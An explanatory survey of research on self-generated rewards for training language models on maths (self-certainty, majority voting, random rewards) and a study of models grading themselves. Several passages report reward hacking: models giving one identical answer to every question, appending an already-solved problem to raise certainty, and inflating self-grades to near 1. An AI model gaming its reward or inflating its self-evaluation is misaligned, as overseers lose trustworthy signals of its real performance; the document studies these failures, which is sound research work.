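In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several models with self-certainty and two similar measures, and tested them every 20 updates. The models trained with self-certainty answered these percentages of MATH500 problems correctly:

| Updates | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4 | 63.6 | 53.2 |
| 20 | 58.3 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
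| 40 | 52.6 | 59.1 | 64.6 |
| 60 | 49.6 | 53.4 | 65.6 |
| 80 | 45.4 | 49.6 | 67.0 |

The first model improved and then became worse than it was at the start. The second, which had already learned to follow instructions, only got worse. The third, which had trained on a lot of mathematics, kept improving.

A count of the first model's answers helps to explain its early rise. Before training, it gave 291 right answers, but 31 of them were in the wrong format. After 20 updates it gave 289 right answers, and only one was in the wrong format. The model had become better at presenting its answers but no better at finding them. After 40 updates, the number of right answers had fallen to 261. (The paper gives this total as 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261.)

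Zhang and colleagues think the models went from too little confidence to too much. In their example, a model had to find the remainder of dividing one polynomial by another. Before training, it found the right answer but kept checking it until it ran out of space. After 40 updates, it solved the problem and stopped. After 80 updates, it added up a row of terms wrongly and gave the result without checking it. Words that often signal a change of direction, such as "but" and "wait", also became rarer during training.

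It is unclear why Zhao and colleagues did not see the same decline with the same base model and training problems. Later work mostly supports Zhang and colleagues' finding. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, tested rewards based on certainty and on agreement, and found that performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing depended more on what the model had already learned than on details of the training method.

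Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to agree with the most common of its 32 answers to each problem. On two sets of training problems, it did about as well as a model trained on checked answers. On a harder set of about 17,400 problems, it reached 75% of the performance that checked answers produced, but its accuracy began to collapse after 400 to 600 updates. Eventually it wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to every question.

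A model that answers "1" to every question earns the full reward, because all 32 answers agree. Unlike an agent with a delusion box, the model did not have to tamper with anything, because the reward measured only agreement. Once every answer earns the same reward, A is 0 for all of them, so the reward no longer changes the model.

### What the base model already knew

In the pentagon example, training never changes which answer is the most common. In a more general analysis by He and colleagues, rewards based on a model's confidence or the agreement among its answers sharpen the preferences it already has. This helps the model if its confident answers are usually right and harms it if they are usually wrong. The difficulty of the problems matters for the same reason. When Zuo and colleagues divided MATH500 into five difficulty levels, their small model gained 45 percentage points on the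 easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

If training mostly brings out what a model already knows, the reward might not need to contain much information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its score on MATH500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. Rewarding incorrect answers raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers in the right format raised it by 13.8.

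GRPO limits how much an update can change a token's probability. The later version of *Spurious Rewards* argues that this limit favours behaviour that was already common, even when the rewards are random and should push the model in no particular direction. If an update could raise a probability by at most 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 could reach only 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.9 could never hit the limit, because no probability can exceed 1. If the model already tends to use a good method, this imbalance could make it use that method more.

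Other researchers think the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the unreliable results to those problems leaking into the model's earlier training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to layers of the network that it links to recalling memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training data that its researchers believe the model had not seen, and found that random rewards mainly changed how varied the model's output was, and that less variety could leave the model stuck with a poor solution. These explanations are compatible, since a memorised answer is also a behaviour that was common before the reward training.

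Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that researchers often measure progress from the score a model gets with a plain prompt, although a few worked examples in the prompt can raise that score without any training. A method meant to improve reasoning should at least raise the score more than those examples do.

The spurious results weaken the evidence for self-generated rewards, especially when that evidence is a Qwen model's score on MATH500. But they don't show that all such rewards are as uninformative as a random one. In Zhao and colleagues' set-up, the model collapsed when trained on random rewards, while self-certainty gave a stable improvement. Majority voting also raised the MATH500 score of a model from another family, Llama 3.1 8B, from 48.6% to 63.7%. Some of that gain may come from better formatting, which could be checked by counting correct answers in any format, as Zhang and colleagues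 did.

Differences between model families also appear in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026). Its best unsupervised reward did better than training on checked answers on two Qwen3 models, but clearly worse on a model from a different family. The researchers stopped each run when accuracy on a validation set was highest, and they gave no detailed scores for runs that collapsed. The results therefore show what these rewards can achieve when training is stopped at the right time.

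### Preventing the collapse

Stopping training early works well but requires some problems with checked answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of their training problems for this purpose and stopped when performance on them peaked, which was also close to the best point for the other tests. They also found two remedies that don't need checked answers. Training only on the one-third of problems where the model's answers agreed most delayed the collapse considerably. The other remedy was to label every problem once, by a vote among the original model's answers, and keep those labels fixed throughout training. This worked about as well as updating the votes during training and was much more stable.

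Zhao and colleagues seem to have found that keeping the judge fixed has the opposite effect. When they calculated self-certainty with a frozen copy of the original model, the model in training learned to exploit the score after about 100 updates. It added a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer, which raised the average certainty, and its accuracy collapsed. With the current model as the judge, training stayed stable. The results probably differ because the researchers fixed different things. A list of final answers stays the same whatever the model writes, but a frozen scoring network scores every new text, so training can lead the model to texts that the network overrates.

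Small sets of questions are safer too. When Shafayat et al. trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it soon gave the same answer to a given problem nearly every time, so there was little left to learn from the vote, and its accuracy remained high. He et al. also found that training on small sets avoided collapse, even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong, though avoiding collapse doesn't mean the model learns the right answers. With a large set, the model keeps seeing new problems, and giving them all the same answer may be easier than solving them.

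Other researchers have tried to improve the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a simple vote loses information, because it treats narrow and large majorities the same and gives nothing to good answers in the minority. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if agreement is strong, and also labels some answers as wrong so that the model can rule them out. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version of it, which should make it harder for a model to earn the reward with a trick that works for only one wording. Alternatively, it takes the reward from a source separate from the current model.

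The number of votes also affects how often the label is right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. A vote among 5 answers picks the right one about 68% of the time, and a vote among 65 does so about 95% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this kind of sampling error and how to adjust training for it on each question. But if the model gives the wrong answer 60% of the time, more votes make the wrong label more likely.

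*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) bases its reward on comparisons of certainty instead of average certainty. It ranks the certainty scores of the tokens within each answer, compares answers at several levels of the ranking, and uses the resulting feedback selectively. The paper reports better results than earlier methods of this kind. The reward still comes entirely from the model's own probabilities, so the model could be rewarded for a mistake it makes with complete confidence.

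An outside check can correct such a mistake. The tool verification paper proposes running answers through a tool before the vote, so that a calculation could expose an error that many of the answers share. He and colleagues also tested self-verification, which relies on some answers being easier to check than to find. For example, multiplying two factors to check their product is much easier than finding them. In their experiments, rewarding the model this way kept improving it, without the collapse they saw when they rewarded confidence or agreement. They call the evidence preliminary, and many questions have no such easy check.

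### Models that grade themselves

A model that votes or becomes more certain affects its reward indirectly. It has a more direct influence if it writes its own grade. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B under three conditions. In the first, the model did a task and received an outside score as its reward. In the second, it also graded its own answer from 0 to 1, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the grade was the reward:

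r = g

The tasks were single-digit arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles in one sentence. Each model trained with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on 100 examples. The second and third conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from the link between grade and reward.

When Llama's grades for its own summaries served as its reward, they rose to about 0.95, while the outside score stayed at about 0.05. When the outside score was the reward, that score reached about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation by subtracting the outside score from the grade. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and about 0.55 when it was not, so more than half of the inflation was present without any incentive to inflate. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 with the incentive and close to zero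 or negative without it.

The outside score for summaries was ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so a grade of 0.75 for a summary with a ROUGE score of 0.20 may not be overconfident. Comparing the conditions avoids most of this problem because the measure was the same in each condition.

Africa and Ting also prove that giving the maximum grade is the best policy whenever honest grading would give a lower reward. If honest grades average 0.2, a model gains 0.8 per answer by always giving itself 1. This is a simple case of the wireheading arguments about ideal planners, but these models did not need to plan. REINFORCE strengthens whatever came before a high reward, and here a high grade always came before one. Once all the grades are near 1, good and bad answers get the same reward, so nothing in training keeps the answers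 good.

Mistral inflated its grades but still got about 75% of the arithmetic problems right. Ignoring the grades when calculating the reward removed much of the inflation, but Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for more capable models. Such models might give themselves high grades because people use grades to decide whether to deploy a model. The experiment did not test this, and it involved only two fairly small models with a very easy way to cheat. Even so, Africa and Ting expect developers will probably have to verify that models cannot influence the channels used to evaluate them.

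### A self-computed signal under a designer's rule

Rewards for certainty and agreement depend on the model's own outputs, but the model does not regulate them. A training program calculates them with a formula that researchers wrote, and the model cannot change that formula to reward a minority answer or give its confidence less weight. The model's reward changes as it learns, as the playroom agent's did, but the reward function stays the same.

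Grading its own work gives a model much more control over its reward, because it can choose any value. Researchers still wrote the rule that turns the grade into the reward. The model's control also made the reward useless for learning the task, because the model had no criterion besides the reward for choosing a grade.

Some newer systems let a model influence what it learns from. In R-Zero, described by He and colleagues, one model invents problems and another solves them. The first earns the most reward when the second is about 50% confident in its answers, which favors problems that are challenging but not impossible. This resembles the agent of Luciw and colleagues, which moved on when it had learned what it could. This is a form of self-regulated practice, but again the researchers chose the 50% target, and the solver learns from the majority vote among its own answers.

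In most of these experiments, the researchers regulated the reward. When they noticed that it had stopped tracking correct answers, they ended the training, chose easier problems or fixed the labels. A model that regulated its own reward would have to detect this problem itself, and it could hardly do so using the same confidence that had produced the faulty reward.
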